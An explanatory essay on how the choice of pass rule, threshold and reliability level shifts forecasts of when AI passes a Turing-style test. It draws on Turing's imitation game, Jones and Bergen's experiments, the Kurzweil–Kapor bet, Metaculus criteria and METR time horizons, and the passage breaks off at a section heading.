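# Success thresholds in forecasts of when AI passes a Turing-style test

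## Turing-style tests and the forecasts built on them

In a Turing-style test, judges try to tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversation game of this kind in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Many later tests copy only part of his format. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, lists versions for musical intelligence and empathy, and one in which computer-generated bird calls would have to fool birds.

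Turing forecast when a machine would pass his test in the same paper that introduced it. Such forecasts usually reach the public as a single year. That year depends on the kind of conversation the forecaster has in mind, the score that counts as a pass and how reliably the machine must reach it. A change in any of these changes the year, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same.

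### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is which. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though typing "I am the woman" doesn't help her, because the man can type it too.

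Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. Later in the paper a man takes B's part, and Jack Copeland, in an introduction to it, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman specifically. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes a computer-imitates-human game, in which the machine tries to pass for a person, the person tries to help the judge, and the judge tries to tell which is which.

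The machine is allowed to bluff. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds over an addition and then gives an answer that is off by 100, which looks more human than answering correctly at once. The human witness's effort also matters, since one who is bored or imitates a chatbot for fun makes it easier for the machine to pass. In the experiment in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), the judge and the human witness both earned a bonus if the judge identified the two witnesses correctly.

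Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because he thought it absurd to settle the question by studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", which would amount to something like a Gallup poll. The game poses a closely related question in "relatively unambiguous words". It also separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, so a machine isn't penalized for lacking human skin, while typed questions can still cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess.

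Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. On his view, playing well shows that a machine can think, but a machine that plays badly might also think, in some way unlike ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would fail as soon as it was asked "Are you a machine?"

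Critics also object that a machine could pass without thinking. Copeland traces this objection to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who argued in 1956 that a machine could in principle play perfectly by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table. Copeland answers that such a machine belongs to a possible world very different from ours, and that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in this one. The objection therefore works only against a definition of thinking, which Turing had not given. Whoever is right, a forecast of when a machine will pass is not a forecast of when machines will think, because they could think before then and, if the critics are right, a pass would not establish that they do.

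### Two parties or three

In the three-party form of the test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge compares a machine with a person and has to say which is which. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing described a two-party form, in which each juror questions one hidden witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Both forms are still used, and they produce different numerical results.

The score in the two-party form is the pass rate. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines it as the proportion of games in which interrogators judged a given kind of witness to be human. If interrogators judge a machine to be human in 90 of 200 games, its pass rate is 45 percent.

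In the three-party form, the corresponding score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human instead of the real person. If judges pick the machine in 110 of 200 games, its win rate is 55 percent.

A judge who flipped a coin would give the machine a score of 50 percent, on average, in both two-party and three-party tests. In a three-party test, every win for the machine is a loss for a person, so if the machine scores 55 percent, the people score 45. The machine's score in a two-party test does not determine the people's score. Judges who gave the machine 45 percent might give real people 70 percent, or 50, depending on how suspicious they are. Proudfoot recounts that in 1952 Turing worried that jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. A person would score zero with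 such a jury. This cannot happen in a three-party test, because the judge has to label one of the two witnesses "human".

Temtsin and colleagues call the three-party form more challenging and more rigorous. Jones and Bergen used two parties because that form is easier to run and because the machine's score in a three-party test also depends on how humanlike the person in the other chat happens to be.

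Terminology varies between papers. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) calls the two-party form "viva voce" and the three-party form "parallel-paired". Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, use "pass rate" for the three-party score as well, so readers who see that term have to check whether the judge had a real person to compare with the machine.

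### What a forecast date means

A dated forecast is a probability distribution over years. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people answer a "when" question by shaping a curve over a range of dates, making it higher where they think the event is more likely. The curve also gives a cumulative probability, the chance that the event will have happened by a given date.

A hypothetical forecaster might give a 25 percent chance that a machine passes some test by the end of 2030, 50 percent by the end of 2033 and 75 percent by the end of 2041, with 5 percent for "never". The median is 2033, when the cumulative probability reaches one half. This means the event is as likely to have happened by the end of 2033 as to come later or not at all. Headlines quote the median, and readers can easily mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen in 2033, but the chance of it happening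 in that particular year is perhaps 8 percent. The middle half of the forecast covers eleven years, eight of them after the median year.

It makes sense to quote the median rather than the average, because a forecast that gives some weight to "never" has no average date but still has a median if "never" gets less than half. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of high-level machine intelligence, and let them pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". In surveys like this, a few answers in the far future can change the average a lot while barely changing the median. The headline figure is the median of the respondents' own medians, so half of them put their 50 percent year earlier and half put it later.

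Forecasts of when AI will pass a Turing-style test are useful only if people can recognise the event when it comes. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that a forecaster whose prediction seems wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Forecasters of machine intelligence can also dispute whether the event has happened, because people tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it (the AI effect).

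Metaculus wants questions whose terms a community of readers could apply in the same way before and after the event. A question about the United States' score in a named annual report on freedom meets this standard, but "When will the United States collapse?" does not. Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have trouble meeting it because AGI is a disputed term for AI with the broad abilities of a person. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that "reaching AGI" is not cleanly resolvable, so platforms have to substitute narrower, concrete conditions. A Turing-style test is attractive because it yields a score, though somebody still has to decide what score is high enough to pass.

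### Three choices behind one year

The forecast "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2033" depends on three choices, which the forecaster may leave the reader to guess.

One is the test itself. It may be a two-party chat, a three-party chat, or something that needs a voice or a body.

A pass rule states in full what result counts as passing: who judges, for how long, what the machine's score has to match or beat, and by what number, which is the threshold. Turing's paper doesn't give a complete pass rule. Proudfoot points out that Turing fixed neither a duration nor a number of games, and that scholars still dispute the scoring. Turing did include figures in a prediction about progress by roughly 2000, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates that prediction from the test and treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as "adjustable parameters".

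The remaining choice is the reliability level, meaning how often the machine has to meet the pass rule across repeated tests, since a machine that passes once may have been lucky.

People confuse the threshold with the reliability level because both are percentages. Suppose a machine passes a test if judges call it human in at least 50 of 100 two-party conversations. A machine that judges call human 50 percent of the time in the long run will pass about 54 percent of such tests. To pass 95 percent of them, it would have to be called human about 58 percent of the time. A higher reliability level therefore requires a better machine, even under the same pass rule, and that machine will probably come later.

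The forecaster's own probability is also a percentage, so a forecast of "80 percent by 2032" is ambiguous. It could mean that judges will call the machine human in 80 percent of conversations by then, that it will meet some pass rule in 80 percent of repeated tests, or that the forecaster is 80 percent sure of a pass on some unstated terms.

### One curve, three dates

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests the best available machine every January, running the same test many times with the same pass rule. It records the success rate, meaning the share of runs in which the machine meets the rule. In January 2030 the machine succeeds in half the runs, so the odds of success are 1 to 1. The odds then double every year. The figures are invented.

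| January | Odds of success | Success rate | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 to 2 | 33% | |
| 2030 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 percent |
| 2031 | 2 to 1 | 67% | |
| 2032 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80 percent |
| 2033 | 8 to 1 | 89% | |
| 2034 | 16 to 1 | 94% | |
| 2035 | 32 to 1 | 97% | |
| 2036 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | |
| 2037 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% | 99 percent |

Three forecasters who all predicted this curve perfectly could still answer "2030", "2032" and "2037" simply because they chose different reliability levels, even though they agreed about what machines would be able to do.

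On a curve of this shape, a success rate q arrives log₂(q/(1−q)) years after the halfway point, which is 0 years for 50 percent, 2 years for 80 percent and about 6.6 years for 99 percent. Going from 80 to 99 percent means cutting failures from 20 in 100 to 1 in 100, and here it takes more than twice as long as going from 50 to 80. If the odds doubled only every two years, the machines would reach 80 percent in 2034 and 99 percent in 2043. Real progress may not follow this curve, but as long as the success rate keeps rising, the stricter level comes later, and slower progress makes the wait longer.

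### Who plans by the date

Sarma and colleagues name government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories among those who have to look ahead in this way. They write about AGI, but the same difficulty applies to any test. Planners work backwards from a forecast date. If a safeguard takes three years to build, then on the invented curve work has to begin in 2027 for the 50 percent date, in 2029 for the 80 percent date and in 2034 for the 99 percent date. If the danger begins when the machine succeeds half the time, a planner who saw the 2037 date without its 99 percent threshold could start seven years too late.

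The right date to watch also depends on the policy being planned. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to what systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely deployed. They would let labour and education policy wait for measurable economic effects. They cite 2024 planning exercises in which participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

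The same RAND study advises planners to hold specific years loosely and prepare for a range of futures, and it treats the operational difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as small. That seems right for national strategy, but it is less reassuring to anyone whose bet or contract depends on the event, because the wording can decide who gets paid. Temtsin and colleagues point to the dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over what "artificial general intelligence" means in their $13 billion contract.

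## Deciding what counts as a pass

A pass rule can fail a machine that imitates people perfectly, or pass one that judges can tell from a person. Checking for the first error means working out how often a perfect imitator would pass. Few rules would pass it every time, because judges often mistake real people for machines and would make the same mistake about the imitator. Checking for the second means working out how often a machine would pass even though judges catch it more often than they would by guessing.

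### The 30 percent bar

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30 percent of the time. Some later testers took this prediction for a pass mark. In 2014 the University of Reading announced on this basis that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

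Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, call this a misinterpretation, and Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also separate the prediction from the criterion. Turing's wording supports them. He replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when a man imitates a woman, and that question contains no percentage. In 1952, as Temtsin and colleagues point out, he also thought it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine passed. He was probably dating two different events, a machine that fools people fairly often around 2000 and one that passes some time after 2050, though he may have changed his estimate by half a century between 1950 and 1952.

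A perfect imitator would win half its three-party games on average, so it would almost certainly reach the 30 percent threshold in a test of 100 games. But much worse machines can reach it too, because it lets a machine pass even when judges identify it correctly 70 percent of the time, well above chance. Jones and Bergen call the benchmark arbitrary, and their later three-party data show how low it is. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 20 of 73 games against one group of judges, two wins short of passing 30 percent.

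### Chance level or human baseline

Jones and Bergen think 50 percent is easier to justify, since it means that judges do no better than chance. In a three-party test, a perfect imitator would win half the time on average, however suspicious the judge is, because the judge has to choose between two equally convincing witnesses.

A fixed pass threshold doesn't suit a two-party test, because a perfect imitator would be judged human only as often as real people are. That rate, the human baseline, depends on the judges.

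Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a two-party test on a public website. Visitors chatted for up to five minutes with another visitor, ELIZA, or one of 45 set-ups of OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After exclusions, there were 4,730 games. The best GPT-4 prompt had a pass rate of 49.7 percent over 855 games, and the worst had a pass rate of 6 percent. The rate was 22 percent for ELIZA, higher than for any GPT-3.5 prompt, and 66 percent for real people.

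In the more controlled 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and randomly assigned them to be witnesses or judges. Each judge questioned one kind of witness for five minutes. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54 percent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 percent, ELIZA in 22 percent and real people in 67 percent.

Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the threshold. Its score of 54 percent easily cleared 30 percent. The score was also statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent, so GPT-4 passed by the rule Jones and Bergen had chosen beforehand. But it fell significantly short, by 13 points, of the human baseline of about 67 percent, which a perfect imitator would have matched with these judges. Jones and Bergen were more careful in the published version of the study than in the preprint, writing that GPT-4 passed "on some interpretations".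 The human baseline is the better rule in the two-party form, because a score of 50 percent there doesn't mean that judges can't tell the machine from a person.

The human baseline has to come from the same test as the model's score. Jones and Bergen cite a two-party pass rate of 77 percent for a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o. That is higher than the 67 percent people scored in 2024, but the comparison is fair only if the judges were equally suspicious both times.

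*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that directly accounts for judges' suspicion. This measure, imitation detectability, averages how often judges correctly recognise people and how often they correctly recognise machines. A perfect imitator scores 50 percent regardless of the judges. For example, judges who call everyone a machine are right about all the machines and none of the people, which averages 50 percent.

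Zhang and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones, on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In the conversation task, judges recognised people 66 percent of the time and machines 47 percent, so the machines' pass rate, the share of the time they were taken for people, was 53 percent. The same calculation works for other two-party tests, such as *Human or Machine?* (2026), in which people judged spoken dialogues, and an online game run by Jannai and colleagues, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Jones and Bergen report the game's results.

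| Test | People called human | Machines called human | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, online game | 73% | 40% | 66.5% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023, best GPT-4 prompt | 66% | 50% | 58% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 56.5% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 72.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, conversation | 66% | 53% | 56.5% |
| *Human or Machine?*, speech | 70% | 16% | 77% |

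By this measure, the spoken systems were easier to identify as machines than ELIZA was in text, so we can infer little about a voice test from a forecast for a text test.

The size of Zhang and colleagues' study can mislead, because its judges rated answers or excerpts that others had produced and couldn't ask their own questions. Many of the 37 AI agents were also old, including Blenderbot and GPT-3.5. Simple machine-learning classifiers beat the human judges at telling people from machines. A program may still easily detect a machine that no person can, so a pass rule that allows automated judges will produce a later date.

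### The three-party experiments

The evidence closest to Turing's format comes from two studies of five-minute conversations that Jones and Bergen released as a preprint in 2025. They published the studies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, together with a 15-minute replication. The first study used 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, and the second used 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge chatted with the human and the AI at the same time on a split screen. The two studies produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

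Some of the models received a persona prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, they still received instructions to convince the judge they were human, along with recent news and details of the game.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Combined, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | |
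| GPT-5 with persona | | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% | |

The figures are win rates, so judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in almost three games out of four. The replication used GPT-5 instead because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

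The prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points, more than the distance between the 30 percent bar and the 50 percent rule. It is fair to ask how much of that gain to credit to the model and how much to the researchers. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. But they also found the persona by trying five prompts on seven models and keeping what worked best. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. Passing without a researcher's help is harder than passing with it, so a pass rule should specify whether that help is allowed.

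The result also depends on who the judges are. Llama with the persona won 65 percent of its games against people from Prolific and 45 percent against students, who could ask one another about slang or lunch spots on campus.

### Passing by not finding a difference

If the machine had to win at least 50 of 100 games, a perfect imitator would fail almost half the time. Running more games wouldn't help, because its score would still fall below 50 percent about half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore used a looser rule, under which a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a perfect imitator passes about 95 percent of the time.

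The looser rule makes a machine more likely to pass when the test is small or careless. Most experiments set out to show a difference, so a weak experiment that finds nothing counts against the researcher. Under the looser rule, the machine passes when the experiment finds no difference, which treats a null result as confirmation. For example, a machine with a true win rate of 40 percent, which judges catch 60 percent of the time, would pass about 74 percent of tests with 36 games, 38 percent of tests with 100 games, and about 1 percent of tests with 400.

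The studies include ELIZA to check that judges aren't choosing at random. If they were, every machine would win half its games, and ELIZA would pass too. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA 77 percent of the time in the five-minute studies and 83 percent in the replication, so most of them were paying attention, and the experiment could detect a poor imitator.

Judges who can usually spot ELIZA might still miss a small flaw in a good imitator. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that if judges miss a program as crude as ELIZA in almost a quarter of games, the test setting is poor. Jones and Bergen found that many people who chose ELIZA thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so their judgments were bad but not random. Either way, the ELIZA control only shows whether judges can detect large differences between a program and a person. Llama's 49 wins in 108 games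 against students counted as a pass, but they are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent.

A stricter rule would set in advance a limit on the judges' accuracy, say 55 percent where guessing would give 50, and pass the machine only if the data rule out anything higher. A perfect imitator would need about 1,100 games to pass 95 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen ran roughly that many in the two five-minute studies combined, spread across six machines.

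### Winning too often

The null-result problem doesn't apply to GPT-4.5, because its win rate was significantly above 50 percent in both groups. But its 73 percent win rate is odd, because a perfect imitator would win only half its games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform people, and that when one does, the researchers ran the experiment badly.

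The first half of that argument has some merit. Judges who pick the machine as the human 73 percent of the time are telling the two apart, even though they mislabel them. Reversing their verdicts would correctly identify the machine in 73 percent of games. If passing means being indistinguishable from a person, Llama did better than GPT-4.5, because its 56 percent is closer to chance.

A model can win most of its games against real people without the experiment being flawed. According to Jones and Bergen, judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. Real people differ in how well they fit that idea, so if two of them competed, one might well win most of the games. Jones and Bergen add that people might have matched the model's score if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

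How to interpret a score above 50 percent depends on what the forecast is for. For someone worried about fraud, a machine taken for a person 73 percent of the time is worse news than one taken for a person half the time. Jones and Bergen's rule uses 50 percent as a minimum, but someone asking whether machines behave like people should treat it as a target with limits on both sides.

### Longer games

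Temtsin and colleagues object to the five-minute limit, which comes from Turing's prediction rather than from his description of the game. They let judges talk for as long as they liked. In 37 three-party games against OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, all but one of the judges identified the machine, giving it a win rate of about 3 percent. These games lasted 14 minutes on average. Counting another 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, only 4 of 74 ended within five minutes, which suggests that judges want more time than most experiments allow.

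In their 15-minute replication, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 people for 396 games and didn't let judges stop early, so conversations ran to a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 and Llama still passed, with win rates of 59 and 56 percent. The replication's length is near the bottom of the 14-to-23-minute range that Temtsin and colleagues had suggested as a practical limit for tests that use the chance level.

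It is also unclear whether time explains their result. In their own data, longer games didn't make correct identification significantly more likely. They used an older model and prompted it to answer in formal language, in two sentences at most, which is nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked for Jones and Bergen. Without a persona, GPT-4o won only 21 percent of its games, even though they lasted just five minutes.

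Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for it than English, and had the model write its own role prompt. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the machine, 16 mistook it for the human and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the speaker was human.

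This is a weaker answer to the complaint about time than it appears. Everyone was judge and witness at once, so the minutes covered both roles, and the median judge asked five questions. The test included no weak machine, such as ELIZA, to check that the judges could detect one. With 36 games, the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent of the time, counting an undecided verdict as half right. The machine passed by the rule that Segersven and Henttonen registered beforehand, but the result is weak evidence that it was indistinguishable from a human.

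A test's difficulty depends on more than its length. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* compares a two-minute chat with a single machine against a five-minute test in which the judge also talks to a real person, takes a short quiz on the instructions and earns a bonus for a correct answer. Judges' accuracy against a very small Llama model with a humanlike prompt was 44 percent (18 of 41) in the first test and 71 percent (22 of 31) in the second. The experiment shows how much the same machine's score can change with the test, but it can't separate the effects of the individual changes because they were all made at once.

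### Turing's own baseline

Taken literally, Turing's criterion compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, rather than using a threshold of 30 or 50 percent. Temtsin and colleagues follow the philosopher Jack Copeland's reading, in which the machine passes if judges do no better against it than against the man.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the man's game, and judges identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43 percent. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin, but a perfect imitator might have failed too, because judges would identify it correctly half the time. Requiring a machine to match the men demands more than perfect imitation of a person if the men are good at the game, and less if they are bad at it. The 43 percent was not significantly different from 50, and Temtsin and colleagues conclude that testers could use the chance level instead and save half the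 work.

Wellyanto and colleagues return to a human impersonator for a different reason. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge has to find a particular person they know. The team built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages. When the system and a friend of the researcher each posed as the researcher, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system played against the real researcher, judges picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds.

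Neither score differs significantly from chance, so if a null result counted as a pass, the system would have passed as a specific human being after 20 rounds. Wellyanto and colleagues don't claim that it passed. They say their study could have detected only large effects, and they treat both scores as suggestive.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, are far more demanding than five minutes of chat. A committee picks three judges and three human foils, whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text for two hours, which comes to 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

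- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

If a machine fools each judge with probability h, independently of the others, its chance of meeting the first condition is 3h² − 2h³. That is the chance of fooling exactly two judges, 3h²(1 − h), plus the chance of fooling all three, h³. The result is 50 percent when h is 50 percent, 84 percent when h is 75 percent, and 97 percent when h is 90 percent. Requiring a majority of three judges makes the chance of meeting the condition higher than h when h is above 50 percent and lower than h when it is below. A machine that fools each judge 30 percent of the time, the figure Turing predicted, would meet the condition only 22 percent of the time.

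Even a perfect imitator is guaranteed only a one-half chance of meeting the second condition. When the four candidates are ordered by median rank, the first is at least level with the other three, and the second is at least level with the two below it. So at least two of the four always meet the condition, and exactly two do if there are no ties. A perfect imitator is as likely as any foil to land in any of the four places, which gives it a chance of at least one half. The possibility of ties raises that chance a little. If judges ranked the candidates completely at random, it would be 9 in 16, or about 56 percent.

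The chance of meeting both conditions depends on how judges behave. Suppose each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine and the others human. A perfect imitator then fools each judge 75 percent of the time. If it fails the first condition, two judges have ranked it last, so it has the lowest median of the four and fails the rank condition too. Its chance of passing a trial is therefore its chance of meeting the rank condition, which is about 56 percent at best. More suspicious judges, who called several candidates machines, could lower that further.

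So a perfect imitator would fail a single trial of this bet almost half the time. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't state how many the computer must pass. If rankings are random and trials are independent, a perfect imitator would succeed in about 92 percent of three-trial sessions if it needs one pass, 59 percent if it needs two, and 18 percent if it needs all three. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029. Each extra session gives the computer another chance to succeed, including by luck if it is a poor imitator.

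### The Metaculus rule

The best-known question of this kind on the forecasting platform Metaculus is *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means the AI communicates with the judges for at least two hours in a row. "Informed" means all the judges and human confederates, who play the same part as Kurzweil's foils, have expert knowledge of current AI and its characteristic failures. "Adversarial" means they all try in good faith to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the confederates.

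Suppose a test has five human confederates and five judges, and the AI wins a judge's vote if it ranks above at least one confederate. It needs three votes to pass. A perfect imitator comes last one time in six, so it wins each vote with probability 5/6. If the judges decide independently, its chance of passing is 7,500 in 7,776, or about 96 percent. Among the rules that can reasonably be called rigorous, this is one of the most likely to pass a perfect imitator.

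The threshold also lets worse machines pass. In that test, a machine passes even if two of the five judges identify it with complete confidence. If each judge had a 45 percent chance of identifying it, the machine would pass 59 percent of such tests, although a judge who guessed would identify it only 17 percent of the time. On a large panel, a machine could pass even if nearly half the judges identified it correctly.

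The difficulty also depends on the number of confederates, which the criterion doesn't specify. With five judges and one confederate, at least three judges have to rank the AI above that person, and a perfect imitator would manage this half the time. With two confederates, it would pass 79 percent of the time.

The Metaculus test is hard because of the people in it, and there is some evidence about how much their expertise matters. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised AI responses more accurately than other judges did. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that people who knew more about language models did better, and that judges improved with practice. In their 2024 and 2026 studies, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference, but participants rated their own knowledge, and hardly any of them can have spent years studying how AI systems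 fail. The Metaculus test instead uses experts who want to win and gives them two hours, compared with 15 minutes for a volunteer from Prolific.

### Which rules machines have met

None of these experiments tested the terms of the bet or the Metaculus question, because none combined two-hour interviews with the panels that those rules require. Forecasters who say that AI "already passed" and forecasters who give a date several years off may therefore agree about what the machines can do but apply different thresholds for a pass.

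| Pass rule | How a perfect imitator does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of 30 percent, five minutes | Passes almost always | GPT-4.5 and Llama met it, even without the persona prompt |
| Pass rate not significantly below 50 percent, two-party | Depends on how readily judges recognise people | GPT-4 met it in 2024 |
| Human baseline, two-party | Equals it on average | GPT-4 fell 13 points short in 2024 |
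| Win rate not significantly below 50 percent, five minutes | Passes about 95 percent of the time | GPT-4.5 and Llama met it with the persona prompt |
| The same, 15 minutes | The same | GPT-5 and Llama met it with the persona prompt |
| Result not significantly different from chance, no time limit | Passes about 95 percent of the time | GPT-4-Turbo failed; ChatGPT 5.2 met it in Finnish, in 36 games |
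| No easier to catch than a man imitating a woman | Depends on the men | GPT-4-Turbo failed |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Passes 50 to 56 percent of single trials if judges call only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine | Not tried |
| Metaculus long, informed, adversarial test | Passes about 96 percent of the time with five confederates and five judges | Not tried |

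## Choosing the number: 50, 80 or 99 percent

Every pass rule that a machine has met so far has a threshold of about 50 percent or lower. Someone unimpressed by that may want to wait for 80 or 99 percent. Raising the number can make a test stricter, but it can also make it impossible to pass or change what it measures, depending on what the number is a percentage of.

### What "99 percent" can refer to

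A forecaster who expects AI to pass a Turing-style test "at 99 percent" by 2035 could mean any of these things:

- Judges will call the machine human in 99 of every 100 two-party conversations.
- The machine will score 99 percent of the human baseline.
- The machine will be able to do 99 percent of some list of tasks or jobs.
- Judges who call the machine human will be 99 percent sure of it.
- Testers will have 99 percent statistical confidence that the machine has met some other threshold.

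A pass rate of 99 percent is different from 99 percent of the human baseline. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, the human baseline was 67 percent, so 99 percent of it is a pass rate of about 66 percent. GPT-4 scored 54 percent, which was 12 points short of that threshold and 45 points short of a 99 percent pass rate.

A percentage of tasks is also ambiguous, because the failures could be concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated reliability level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on GPT-5 with a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about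 a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the same way, "99 percent" could describe an AI that always fails at one task in a hundred, or one that fails at every task once in a hundred attempts. The first AI would be useless to anyone who needs that one task done, while the second would almost always complete it.

A judge's confidence is a poor measure of how well the machine did. Jones and Bergen report a game in which the judge was 100 percent sure that GPT-4 was human, because it seemed to take a while to google Addis Ababa. In another, the judge was 100 percent sure that a real person was an AI, partly because the answers were slow.

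Statistical confidence depends on the number of games as well as on the machine. With enough games, testers could be 99 percent confident that a machine's win rate is above 30 percent even if its true win rate is only 35 percent.

In a three-party test, a 99 percent win rate would mean that judges almost always pick the machine as the human. That is further from indistinguishability than GPT-4.5's 73 percent. A perfect imitator's chance of winning at least 99 games out of 100 is less than one in a billion billion billion. A forecaster who wants a stricter three-party test should keep the target at 50 percent and allow less deviation from it, or require the machine to pass more reliably when testers repeat the whole test.

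### Chance and the human baseline

The argument for 50 percent as the chance level works only when a judge has to choose between two witnesses. A judge who had to find one machine among four candidates would be right 25 percent of the time by guessing, and a program that guessed at the fix for a software bug would almost never be right. METR's 50 percent threshold is therefore far above chance, and reaching it doesn't make an AI indistinguishable from a human.

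The human baseline carries over more easily, since "as reliable as a person" makes sense for a chat, a bug fix or a tax return. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to METR's data by defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post's rough estimate for human-level horizons is 2026 to 2027.

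The weak point of this measure is its human data. METR hired people mainly to find out how long tasks take, and they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, according to a January post from METR (2026) by one of the method's main authors. Errors in the human success rate can have a huge effect because the horizon is the point where the human and machine success curves cross. If both curves fall at nearly the same rate as tasks get longer, they may cross at an absurdly long task length or never. A related LessWrong page is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years. A commenter there asks what it would even mean for a hired person to have a 50 or 80 percent chance of succeeding at a year-long task.

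The human baseline is a good principle, but someone has to measure it properly. This is fairly easy for conversation, because the human witnesses are already in the experiment, but nobody has done it for tasks that take months.

### The cost of a failure

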